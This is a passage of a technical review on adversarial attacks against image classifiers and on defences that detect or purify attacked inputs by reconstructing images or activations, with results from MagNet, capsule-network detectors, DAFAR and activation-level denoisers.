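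| Attacked layer | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 79 | 66 | 57 | 50 | 45 |
| fc7 | 32 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

At δ = 10, the attack can make fc7 activations nearly match those of an unrelated photograph, but it moves conv2 activations only a third of the way. An attack that stops partway might produce a reconstruction that mixes the two images. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw a similar effect when they interpolated between the activations of two clean images. Reconstructions from conv5 showed one image laid over the other, while those from fc6 showed one image gradually changing shape into the other.

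The sources support the expectation about early layers for visible content, but it is less certain that the perturbation itself survives. Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty discourages fine noise of any kind, and they point out that adversarial perturbations consist largely of such noise. Trained reconstruction networks also lose fine detail. Even when Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's first layer together with a reconstruction network, the output was slightly blurred because that layer skips positions and then pools its outputs. A reconstruction from an early layer can therefore look like the attacked image but lack part of what made it adversarial.

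The deep-layer activations do not determine whether the input was the attacked image or a picture resembling the guide. The attacked image matches its own activations perfectly, so an exact inversion could have returned it, including the source object. The search instead found a picture resembling the guide because that picture also matched the activations closely and was easier to reach from random noise under a smoothness penalty.

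Ordinary attacks aim only for a wrong label, and the deep activations they produce can be less natural. Sabour and colleagues found that activations from their own attack fitted in among those of clean images near the guide. On their main network, 71% of the attacked images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Examples from the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues did not fit in among their neighbours. Reconstructions from ordinary attacks therefore need not show a clear object of the wrong class.

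Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, using ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. For the standard classifier, some reconstructions changed substantially. In one, a fire engine changed colour and shape so much that it no longer looked like a fire engine. For the adversarially trained classifier, reconstructions of attacked images were about as faithful as those of the originals, even though the attacks had changed the predicted label. Teterwak and colleagues compared a small selection of images on which the attacks fooled both classifiers, and judged the reconstructions by eye.

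The difference probably has two causes. A given perturbation should shift the logits of an adversarially trained classifier less, and a given shift in those logits also changes the reconstruction less. When Teterwak and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the logits of both classifiers, the content of the reconstructions changed much more for the standard one.

Teterwak and colleagues also reconstructed clean ImageNet photographs that the classifier had misclassified, and the results were as faithful as those for correctly classified photographs. They infer that the logits represented these images well but the class boundaries were in the wrong place. If the same holds for an attack that barely crosses a boundary, a person looking at the reconstruction will see nothing wrong.

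Wu and colleagues show the opposite outcome with a photograph of a man in a hat, which their classifier labelled "no hat". When they decoded the activations layer by layer, the hat disappeared over the series of pictures. This is a single example of an ordinary mistake, and the classifier had been trained jointly with its reconstruction network. It shows that a wrong prediction can appear in the reconstructed picture, but not how often this happens or whether joint training makes it more likely.

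The *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022) describes an MNIST experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who trained a classifier and a network that reconstructs images from the classifier's logits, using only clean digits for both. Reconstructions of fast gradient and BIM examples were visibly noisier than those of clean digits, and a detector could use this difference.

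### Why the training images decide the picture

All the trained reconstruction networks described so far learned from clean images. According to *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), this is usual for defences that rebuild the input, which only occasionally train on adversarial examples as well.

*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) trains a network on pairs of attacked and clean images to recover the clean image from the attacked one. The loss combines the absolute difference between output and original in each pixel, a comparison of their features in the third block of a VGG16 classifier, and a term that rewards outputs the attacked classifier labels correctly. Subtracting the output from the attacked image gives an estimate of the perturbation, which the method uses to identify the type of attack. The network takes pixels as input,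 but a network that took the attacked image's activations instead could be trained with the same targets.

We can use the averaging result to work out how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose the loss is squared error, and one pattern of activations comes from a clean image A 80% of the time and from an attacked copy of another image, B, 20% of the time.

In clean-only training, the attacked copy never appears. The only target for this pattern is A, so the best output is A. In paired training, the target is A in 80% of cases and the clean image B in the other 20%, so the best output is

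0.8A + 0.2B

Paired training produces a picture of A with a faint image of B over it. Where a pixel is 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, paired training gives 0.74 and clean-only training gives 0.9.

The faint image of B would look the same if the target were the attacked copy instead of clean B, because the two differ by at most ε in each pixel. It appears because the training set includes attacked images, and its strength depends on how many there are. Doubling the number of attacked copies, without changing the classifier, the activations or the attack, would change the best output to two thirds A and one third B, and the pixel's value to 0.63.

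The loss also affects which image the network returns. With absolute error, the best value for each pixel is the median of the targets, which is A's value because A accounts for more than half the cases. A network with an adversarial loss and a random input could return a sharp picture of A most of the time and of B otherwise.

Now suppose the input is the attacked copy of B. After clean-only training, the network reconstructs A, which differs from the input by about 0.8 at the pixel above, an error large enough that it could expose the attack. After paired training, the reconstructed pixel is still 0.64 away from its value in clean B, so the network has not restored the image. No reconstruction network can restore B every time from activations identical to those of A. Paired training can recover B only if the attacked copy's activations differ from A's, and a detector needs such a difference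 too.

Real inputs rarely produce identical activations, but a reconstruction network usually gives similar outputs for similar activations, so it can blend nearby cases in the same way. Sabour and colleagues' attack comes close to an exact match at fc7. A network trained on clean images should decode the adversarial image's fc7 activations into something like the guide image, because clean images with similar activations look like the guide.

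Many attacks instead produce activations unlike those of any clean image. Training only on clean images doesn't directly constrain the output for such activations, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates. This could explain the noisy digits in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, but the output need not look wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their networks random activations, drawing each value independently from its usual range. Random conv5 activations produced images resembling abstract art, but random activations for the fully connected layers produced much more realistic pictures. A realistic reconstruction from a deep layer is therefore only weak evidence that the activations came from an ordinary image.

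### When the training images differ from the classifier's

A reconstruction network can be trained without the classifier's own training images. Yang and colleagues studied the risk that someone could rebuild a person's photograph from a face-recognition system's predictions. Such an attacker would not have the system's training data, so the researchers trained the reconstruction network on other faces, of the kind anyone could collect from the internet, together with the classifier's predictions for them. The network still produced accurate reconstructions. Adding general images could improve the results even when the original training data was available. The extra faces apparently helped the network learn features that most faces share, and so choose among the many images compatible with a prediction.

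Changing the form of the predictions did far more damage. Yang and colleagues kept the largest fifth of the values in each prediction and set the rest to zero. A network trained on complete predictions then reconstructed images poorly, which they attribute to overfitting. Dosovitskiy and Brox's apple test suggests another reason, since the discarded small values carry much of the information about the picture. But a network trained on the truncated predictions produced better faces from the same reduced information, so the mismatch between training and use caused at least part of the failure. Attacked activations can create a similar mismatch for a network trained only on clean ones.

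In the extreme case, Yang and colleagues reduced each training prediction to 1 for the top class and 0 for the others. The network then produces one representative face for each person the classifier recognises. If the network is trained with squared error, that face would be the average of the training images the classifier assigns to that person.

Teterwak and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping a classifier and a reconstruction network that had both trained on ImageNet but giving them pictures from CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The reconstructions were substantially better with the adversarially trained classifier than with the standard one. When they rotated ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees, textures such as undergrowth were reconstructed fairly well, but animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet, were badly distorted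 even with the adversarially trained classifier. Nobody had attacked these photographs, so a poor reconstruction can also mean that a clean image is unlike the training data.

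## Using reconstruction error to detect adversarial images

Reconstruction error can expose an attack only if the attack changes the reconstruction. A successful attack changes the predicted class, so several detectors pass the predicted class to the reconstruction network.

### Rebuilding the image from the predicted class

Suppose a reconstruction network is trained on clean digits and receives a digit's class and a few numbers for its style, such as slant and thickness. The network draws a similar 9 if the classifier labels a 9 correctly, but if an attack makes the classifier label the 9 as a 1, the network draws a 1, without the loop of the 9.

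An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose reconstructions are normally wrong by 0.1 at every pixel, and the missing loop makes 60 pixels wrong by 0.9. The distances between input and reconstruction are then:

correct class: √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8
wrong class: √(724 × 0.1² + 60 × 0.9²) ≈ 7.5

The perturbation adds nothing to this difference, so making it smaller would not help the attacker. The distance depends on how different the two classes look. If only 5 pixels distinguished them, the distance would be 3.4, which could easily fall within the normal range for clean images.

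The style numbers must also leave out enough detail. If they describe the 9 completely, the network can redraw the 9 without using the class, and the error stays low.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this in the MNIST experiment mentioned earlier (*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, 2016). They attached a decoder to a classifier, forming an autoencoder with a 10-unit bottleneck, and fed the classifier's logits into the bottleneck. They then attacked the classifier in many small steps. The average difference between input and reconstruction detected adversarial images with an AUROC of 96.2%.

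For this experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel raised the weight of the attack's distance penalty from 0.001, the value in their other tests, to 1. A heavier penalty favours smaller perturbations, so the detector was probably not just responding to large ones. But they give no reason for the change and no result at the original setting. Their main detector, which uses the principal components of the pixels, reached 100% on MNIST under the lighter penalty, so the two detectors' figures aren't comparable. They did not attack the decoder-based detector directly, and warn that future attacks may bypass all their detectors.

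### Capsule networks

Capsule networks allow a stricter design, in which the reconstruction network receives only the predicted class's activations. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector instead of a single number. The vector indicates whether a feature is present and describes its attributes. The last layer has one capsule per class.

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, trained a capsule network to classify clean images and to reconstruct each one from the capsule of its correct class, with the other capsules set to zero. For a new image, the network reconstructs from the capsule of the predicted class. When an attack made the network label a 6 and a 9 as 1s, the reconstructions looked more like 1s than like the inputs. Frosst et al. flagged images whose reconstruction error exceeded a threshold, set to give a 5% false positive rate on clean images, so neither training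 nor calibration requires adversarial images.

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compared this design with two ordinary convolutional networks of the same size and similar accuracy. The "grouped" network divides its second-to-last layer into one set of units per class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's set. The "whole-layer" network reconstructs it from the entire layer. All three designs use a reconstruction network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 1,024 units.

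The table gives their results for targeted attacks. The first number is the percentage of attacked images that were classified as the target class, and the second is the percentage that were also undetected. For PGD, ε was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | Attack | Capsule | Grouped | Whole-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
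| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 26 | 87 / 37 | 99 / 81 |
| SVHN | PGD | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 90 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 94 |

The Carlini-Wagner results on the two simpler datasets support the reasoning behind the method. Restricting the reconstruction to the predicted class cut the share of attacks that went undetected from 47% to 8% on MNIST and from 81% to 37% on Fashion-MNIST, without changing the type of network.

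On SVHN, nearly all Carlini-Wagner images evaded every detector. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the distance measure, which reflects visual similarity less well for colour photographs. The earlier example shows how this could happen. With 3,072 colour values and a typical error of 0.1, a clean image has a distance of 5.5. If the wrong digit changes 60 pixels by 0.3 in each colour, the distance rises only to 6.7, and the distances for clean photographs may easily vary by that much.

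Qin and colleagues say the capsule network almost always had the lowest undetected rate. One exception is untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where it missed 51% of attacked images, compared with 24% for the grouped network and 34% for the whole-layer one. In an untargeted attack, the attacker can choose whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. For a capsule network, that may be a similar-looking class, such as a coat instead of a shirt, in which case the reconstruction changes little.

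The detectors also flagged unusual clean images, which is useful when the network misclassifies them. When Qin and colleagues changed the contrast of clean MNIST digits, the capsule network misclassified 92% of them and flagged every one it misclassified. The grouped network misclassified 72%, and 33% of all the digits were both misclassified and unflagged.

### Comparing an image with its own reconstructions

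A single threshold is applied to all images, although some are harder to rebuild than others. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) adds two tests that avoid this problem. One of them, the local-best test, rebuilds the image from each class capsule and flags the image if the predicted class does not give the smallest error. This test suits clean MNIST digits well, since the correct capsule gave a much lower error than the others when Qin and colleagues measured it.

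The cycle-consistency test runs the classifier on the reconstruction and flags the input if the label changes. It can catch attacks that the reconstruction-error threshold misses. Suppose the classifier labels a 9 as a 1, but the capsule contains enough detail to redraw the 9. The reconstruction error is then low, but the classifier will probably label the redrawn digit a 9, so the test flags the image. If the network draws a convincing 1 instead, the labels match and the image passes the cycle-consistency test, but the reconstruction error is large and the threshold catches it.

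Some attacks produce neither outcome. When Frosst and colleagues reconstructed fast gradient examples from every capsule, none of the resulting images looked sensible, not even the one for the correct class. The predicted class could still have the smallest error when all the errors are large, so the local-best test needs to be combined with the threshold.

The cycle test also requires a network trained for it. On a capsule network trained without a cycle-consistency loss, it flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adding that loss and using all three tests gave better detection than using the original network with only the threshold and local-best tests. This comparison changes both the training and the set of tests, so it does not separate their effects.

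### An attack that also lowers the error

The reconstruction error is differentiable, so an attacker can reduce it by gradient descent. Frosst and colleagues added this to BIM, and Qin and colleagues built a version based on PGD. Each iteration of the untargeted attack has two parts:

δ ← clip( δ + cβ · sign(∇ classification loss) )
δ ← clip( δ − c(1 − β) · sign(∇ reconstruction error) )

Here δ is the perturbation, c is the step size and clip keeps the change to every pixel within ε. The first line pushes the image away from its correct class. The second makes the image easier to rebuild from the class the network now predicts. The weight β balances the two aims. Qin and colleagues tuned it for each network and dataset to get as many images as possible past the detector. For targeted attacks, alternating between the aims worked better than combining them in one loss.

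The targeted results, in the same format as before, were:

| Dataset | Capsule | Grouped | Whole-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 / 34 | 99 / 68 | 96 / 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54 / 30 | 78 / 72 | 95 / 88 |
| SVHN | 82 / 79 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 99 |

(The grouped result for Fashion-MNIST comes from the paper's appendix. The main table gives 90 / 84, which is identical to the appendix's result for a different attack.)

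On MNIST, PGD alone got no images past the capsule detector, while the new attack got 34% past it, although its success rate at reaching the target fell from 86% to 51%. The capsule network therefore hindered the attack mostly by resisting misclassification. Its detector still missed 66% of the MNIST attacks that reached their target, compared with 69% for the grouped network and 75% for the whole-layer one. On Fashion-MNIST the capsule detector was clearly better, missing 55% of successful attacks while the other two missed more than 90%. On SVHN, all three missed at least 97%.

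The attacker needs access to the network to get these results. When Qin and colleagues used a substitute capsule network to create the targeted attack and then transferred it to the original, only 1% of MNIST images were classified as the target class and escaped detection.

Some of the capsule network's resistance may also be specific to the attacks they chose. They acknowledge earlier evidence that capsule networks are not more robust than convolutional ones against every attack. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) later introduced an attack designed for capsule networks.

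### Attacked images that look like the target class

Many of the images that escaped the capsule detector no longer looked like their original class. When Frosst and colleagues attacked SVHN photographs with 0 as the target, several of the resulting images looked like 0s. With trousers as the target on Fashion-MNIST, only the images made to attack the capsule network resembled trousers, and no attack made that network classify a shoe as trousers. Qin and colleagues saw the same effect in randomly chosen SVHN images with ε = 25/255.

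The attack's second aim helps to explain this. To get a low error under the label 0, the attacker needs an image that the network can rebuild from the capsule for 0, which has only learned to rebuild 0s. In a low-contrast photograph, changing each pixel by 25 grey levels may be enough to redraw much of a digit.

The success of an attack also depended on how closely the target class resembled the original. In the first version of their paper, Qin and colleagues report that attacks on ankle boots succeeded only when the target was a sandal or a sneaker, while shirts could be misclassified as T-shirts, pullovers, dresses or coats. The two convolutional networks showed no such pattern.

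Qin and colleagues say that a detector is arguably behaving correctly when it accepts an attacked image that really looks like a 0. On this view, the undetected rates overstate the detector's failures, but it is unclear by how much, because they judged the resemblance by eye and did not count how many images had it. They also state in the first version of the paper that some of the successful attacks were adversarial in the ordinary sense, with no visible change of class.

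The evidence for harder images is more limited. The first version named CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as datasets where two images with similar content can be far apart in pixel distance. The later version tests CIFAR-10 with a deeper reconstruction network and ε = 8/255. It reports that transferred attacks went undetected much less often than direct ones, and that detection was better when the reconstruction used only the predicted class. But it gives these results only as curves, and does not report whether the attacked CIFAR-10 images resembled their target classes.

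Qin and colleagues doubt that the method in its current form would work on ImageNet. Besides the problem with pixel distance, an ImageNet photograph usually contains much more than the object that determines its label. There is no obvious reason why a capsule for "dog" would encode the sofa behind the dog, but the detector still counts every error in the sofa's reconstruction.

### DAFAR

*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses activations from earlier in the classifier, which still describe the whole scene. Its decoder receives the output of the feature-extraction layers but no class label, so detection depends on the attack changing those features enough to spoil the reconstruction. On MNIST, fast gradient examples with ε = 0.3 moved the features by an average distance of 103, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moved them by 36.

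Like Wu and colleagues, they train the classifier and the decoder together, using only clean images. They then subtract each clean image's reconstruction from the original and train a second autoencoder on the resulting difference images. The detection score for a new input measures how badly the second autoencoder reconstructs its difference image. The method can therefore flag an input with an unusual pattern of errors even if the total error is ordinary.

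If an input passes detection, DAFAR classifies its reconstruction instead of the original, to undo attacks too weak to change the features much. On clean MNIST digits, this step lowered accuracy only from 99.14% to 99.04%.

The detector caught every fast gradient example on MNIST at every perturbation size tested and flagged 0.16% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10, it caught every example at most sizes but missed some of the smallest perturbations, and it flagged 3.5% of clean images. With both steps, accuracy was close to 100% on an equal mix of clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD examples. Liu and colleagues made the PGD examples only from images the classifier had labelled correctly, which helps explain why accuracy exceeded the classifier's usual 86%.

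These figures are much better than the capsule detector's on SVHN. Earlier features may allow more accurate reconstructions of clean images, making disturbances stand out more. The attacks were also easier to detect, because Liu and colleagues tested only attacks that ignore the defence. They argue that companies keep their models and defences confidential, so attackers will rarely know the details. Because both autoencoders are ordinary neural networks, an attacker who did know the details could try to lower the score by gradient descent, as Qin and colleagues did.

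Liu and colleagues also describe the decoder as a plug-in that leaves the classifier unmodified. But they trained the decoder and classifier together, so their results do not show how well a decoder added to an existing classifier would perform.

### Training on mismatched class and content

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from the opposite problem: an autoencoder trained only on clean images may also rebuild attacked images well. A slightly perturbed image is close to a clean one, so a network that generalises to new clean images may generalise to it too. In their tests, an ordinary autoencoder detected L2 PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 51%.

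Their decoder takes the classifier's logits and 64 numbers from a new encoder that represent the image's content. They first soften the logits by dividing them by a constant and applying softmax. An adversarial example should combine the original content with the wrong class. To imitate this without running an attack, they keep each clean image's content and move the largest class value to another class, producing several mismatched pairs per image.

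Training teaches the decoder to rebuild the image from its matching pair and adds two penalties for mismatched pairs. The first applies if any mismatched reconstruction is too close to the original image. Writing D for the smallest average difference per pixel, it is

max(0, d − D)

With d = 0.2, the value used for CIFAR-10, a smallest difference of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.15, and a difference of 0.2 or more gives no penalty. The second penalty has the same form but applies when two reconstructions with different wrong classes are too close. Although every training image is clean, the decoder also learns to handle combinations of features that clean images would not produce.

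The table compares the AUROC, in per cent, of three detectors, in this order: the ordinary autoencoder, a decoder that receives only the logits, and the detector trained on mismatched pairs. The L∞ PGD attack used ε = 0.15, or 38 grey levels.

| Dataset | PGD, L2 | PGD, L∞ | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66 / 83 / 98 | 80 / 86 / 98 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| SVHN | 59 / 54 / 89 | 92 / 64 / 99 | 83 / 70 / 91 |
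| CIFAR-10 | 51 / 62 / 84 | 78 / 77 / 94 | 75 / 68 / 85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 / 65 / 71 | 77 / 75 / 89 | 86 / 80 / 88 |

Mismatched training helped most against L2 PGD, but detection was still limited on harder images. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 54% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 27% on CIFAR-100.

Detection depended on the two penalties as well as on giving the decoder both content and class. Against L∞ PGD on CIFAR-10, a decoder with both inputs but neither penalty had an AUROC of 77%. Adding only the first penalty lowered this to 73%, adding only the second raised it to 89%, and adding both raised it to 94%. The second penalty probably matters most because it compares reconstructions with the same content but different classes. The decoder can make these differ only by using the class, which this kind of detector needs it to do.

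Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack that minimises the reconstruction error while raising the classification loss. The classifier stayed accurate when the attack gave most weight to reconstruction error, and the detector's AUROC stayed high when the attack gave most weight to misclassification. They conclude that the detector resists adaptive attacks well. But they plot the two outcomes separately, so it is unclear how many images fooled both the classifier and the detector. The attack also ran for only about 20 steps, whereas Qin and colleagues used between 200 and 1,000.

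### Raising the error on purpose

Reconstruction error is also used to recognise AI-generated images, and recent work shows that an attacker can easily manipulate it there. Many image generators produce a compressed code and turn it into pixels with the decoder of an autoencoder. That autoencoder usually rebuilds the generator's own images more accurately than real photographs, so a low error suggests the image is generated. An attacker who wants a generated image to pass as real must therefore raise the error.

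*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests two attacks on these detectors, both using PGD with 20 steps. One moves the image's code as far as possible from its original value. The other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. The paper tests both attacks on three detectors, using 300 generated images and 100 unmodified real ones.

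With perturbations of 3 or 4 grey levels out of 255, the AUROC generally fell to 50% or below. The attack that targets LPIPS was stronger, but its changes were easier to see. Both attacks still worked when the detector used a different autoencoder from the one attacked, and they remained largely effective after JPEG compression and blurring. Demchenko and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the principle behind these detectors and not from any one design.

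This is strong evidence that small perturbations can control reconstruction error, but their attacker had an easier task than one facing a capsule detector. Almost any unusual change to an image makes it harder to rebuild, and their attacker did not also have to fool a classifier. To evade a detector of adversarial examples, an attacker must lower the error while keeping the wrong label. Raising the error could still help someone disrupt such a system, because the detector would reject harmless images.

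## Restoring a clean image or clean activations before classifying

Rejecting an attacked image is not always enough. A self-driving car that detects an altered stop sign still has to recognize it as a stop sign, as Morimoto, Morita and Ono point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026). Purification tries to recover the correct label by rebuilding the image, or sometimes its activations, and classifying the result. DAFAR does this with every input that passes its detector.

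A change in the classifier's label after reconstruction also suggests that the input is adversarial, and the cycle-consistency test for capsule networks uses this signal. If an attack's wrong label stays the same after reconstruction, the label is not corrected and the test does not detect the attack.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines detection with purification, using autoencoders trained only on clean images. The autoencoders take pixels as input and don't use the classifier's hidden layers, so MagNet is a useful baseline for methods that do.

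Their basic detector flags an image if its reconstruction error is above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, they add detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for the image with those for its reconstruction, which can reveal an attack even when the two pictures are nearly identical. Before applying softmax, they divide the logits by a constant called the temperature, because otherwise confident predictions get almost the same probabilities. For example, if there are two classes and the top logit leads by 20 for the image and by 10 for the reconstruction, softmax gives the top class over 99.99% both times. With a temperature of 10, the probabilities are 88% and 73%.

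Images that pass every detector go through another autoencoder, the reformer, and the classifier labels the reformer's output. The detectors and the reformer stop different attacks. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a low confidence setting κ, the perturbations were small and the reformer removed most of them. With a high κ, the reformer failed but the detectors caught the images. Protection was weakest at intermediate κ but stayed above 80%.

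Against attacks designed without knowledge of the defense, MagNet's accuracy was above 99% in nine of ten attack settings on MNIST, and between 76% and 100% on CIFAR-10. These figures count a rejected attack as correct, so they can exceed the classifier's accuracy on clean images. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker with the reformer's parameters can treat the reformer and the classifier as one network. Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack this way on CIFAR-10, without the detectors, and accuracy fell to about 0%. In response, they trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewards differences between their outputs, and picked one at random for each use. Accuracy then stayed just above 80%.

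That figure comes almost entirely from choosing the autoencoder at random. An attack made for one autoencoder left accuracy at 90% to 94% when MagNet used a different one, and at about 0% when it used the same one. With eight autoencoders, MagNet picks a different one seven times in eight, which gives an expected accuracy of about 81% (7/8 of 92.5%). The defence relied on attacks not transferring between autoencoders, and Meng and Chen tested this only with κ = 0, for attacks at the decision boundary.

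Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, made attacks that do transfer. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ_class(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ(x′) is the image rebuilt by the attacker's reformer j, and ℓ_class is the Carlini-Wagner loss for the target class, with κ = 1. Dⱼ is the score of the attacker's detector j, and τⱼ is its threshold. The attacker's thresholds flag 1% of clean images, while MagNet's flag 0.1%, so an image that passes the attacker's detectors will probably pass MagNet's. An image that fools all 32 of the attacker's autoencoders probably exploits something they have in common, so it is likely to fool a new one.

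The attack on MagNet reached its target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, without access to any of the defender's autoencoders. It needed perturbations about 40% to 50% larger than an attack on the undefended classifier, with the average L2 distance rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, which uses paired training to teach a generator to turn fast gradient examples back into clean images. They attacked the generator and classifier together and succeeded every time, with average distances of 2.17 on MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.04 and 0.43 for the undefended classifiers. The attack also made the generator enlarge the perturbation it was supposed to remove, increasing the average distance from the original images from 4.3 before the repair to 5.8 after it.

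### Matching activations instead of pixels

A denoiser can fail even when an attacker doesn't target it, because it rarely removes a perturbation completely. Liao, Liang and colleagues found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) that a standard denoiser leaves a small amount of adversarial noise, which the classifier's layers progressively amplify until the label is wrong again.

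The two-layer network from the discussion of small perturbations shows how this happens. The attack shifted each first-layer unit by 0.77 and the second-layer unit by 77. If a denoiser removes 80% of the perturbation evenly, the rest shifts each first-layer unit by 0.15, about a tenth of its ordinary variation, but still shifts the second-layer unit by 15, slightly more than its ordinary variation of 14. Random noise of the same size would shift the second-layer unit by only about 0.3. A pixel-based loss is the same for this noise as for the remaining perturbation, so training doesn't teach the denoiser to remove the harmful perturbation first.

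Liao and colleagues therefore compare activations. If x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised one and f_l(x) the classifier's activations at layer l, the loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

or the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, with the loss taken at the second-layer unit, the adversarial leftover costs 15 and the random one 0.3. The denoiser still takes in and returns an image, and the classifier's weights do not change.

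*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes three versions of the method. One compares the activations of the last convolutional layer and another compares the logits, both using paired training. The third replaces the comparison with the classifier's loss on the correct label, so it needs labelled images. The method won first place among the defences in the competition, which was part of NIPS 2017.

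The competition result did not hold against an attacker with full access. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network and reduced accuracy to 0%. Training the denoiser on activations corrects what it removes from known attacks, but an attacker can still use the denoiser's gradients to craft new ones.

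Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring*, also report that leftover noise grows quickly with depth. They add a second network that repairs the activations between the classifier's encoder and its final classification layers. To train it, they take activations h that lead to a correct label and activations h̃ that do not, and mix them at random:

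αh + (1 − α)h̃, with α between 0 and 1

The second network learns to change the mixture so that the final layers label it correctly. On a ResNet-50, adding this network to the denoiser raised accuracy under attack in all twelve combinations of dataset, attack and perturbation size. The gain was between 0.4 and 3.2 points in eleven of them and 16.8 points in the other. Most of the protection therefore came from the denoiser.

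Accuracy on clean images fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.6% to 91.2% with VGG16 and from 93.2% to 92.5% with an 18-layer ResNet. On ImageNet, it fell from 74.2% to 73.1% with ResNet-50.

One result suggests that the denoiser learned something specific to its training attacks. For one attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.2% as ε increased from 4 to 16, although a larger perturbation hides more of the original image. A stronger perturbation may be easier to recognise, and if the attack computes it from the correct label, it can even contain information about that label. The "white-box" tests do not show whether the denoiser depends on the attacks it was trained on, because Li and colleagues use the term for any attack computed on the protected classifier, whether or not it takes the defence into account.

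### Denoising autoencoders between the layers

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, leave the image alone and repair only the activations. They insert a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover data from a noisy copy, after one or more hidden layers. If hₖ is the output of layer k, the next layer receives

Dₖ(Eₖ(hₖ + nₖ))

where nₖ is random noise, and Eₖ and Dₖ are the encoder and decoder.

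A well-trained denoising autoencoder moves its input towards more likely data. For small noise of standard deviation σ, the change it makes, divided by σ², approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density. A single activation with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s shows what this does to an attack. If the activation follows a Gaussian distribution, the denoiser that minimises squared error multiplies it by

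s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the denoiser keeps 99% of a deviation along a direction where clean data has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.01% where the standard deviation is 0.001. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, nearly the whole attack lay along a direction where clean data varies this little, so this denoiser would remove the attack almost completely and barely affect the clean part of the signal.

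The denoiser would not remove an attack that moves activations along directions in which clean data also varies. Lamb and colleagues therefore add paired training. One part of the loss trains the autoencoder to recover hₖ from a noisy copy of hₖ, and the other trains it to recover the same hₖ from the activations of an attacked copy of the image. They train the autoencoders and the classifier together, and also train the classifier to label attacked images correctly. A fortified network is thus an adversarially trained classifier with autoencoders added, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a benefit only for this combination.

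They recommend repairing several layers because no single depth is ideal. Unusual activations are easier to recognise deep in the network, but by then an attack may have turned them into ordinary activations of the wrong class. For example, an autoencoder placed after softmax could detect only an unnatural combination of class probabilities.

### Hidden space and pixel space

Lamb and colleagues tested whether attacks are easier to recognise in hidden layers. They trained small, fully connected networks normally on MNIST and attached autoencoders of different sizes, some to reconstruct the pixels and others to reconstruct hidden activations. They divided the total reconstruction error on fast gradient examples with ε = 0.3 by the total error on clean images, so a ratio well above 1 meant that the attacked images stood out.

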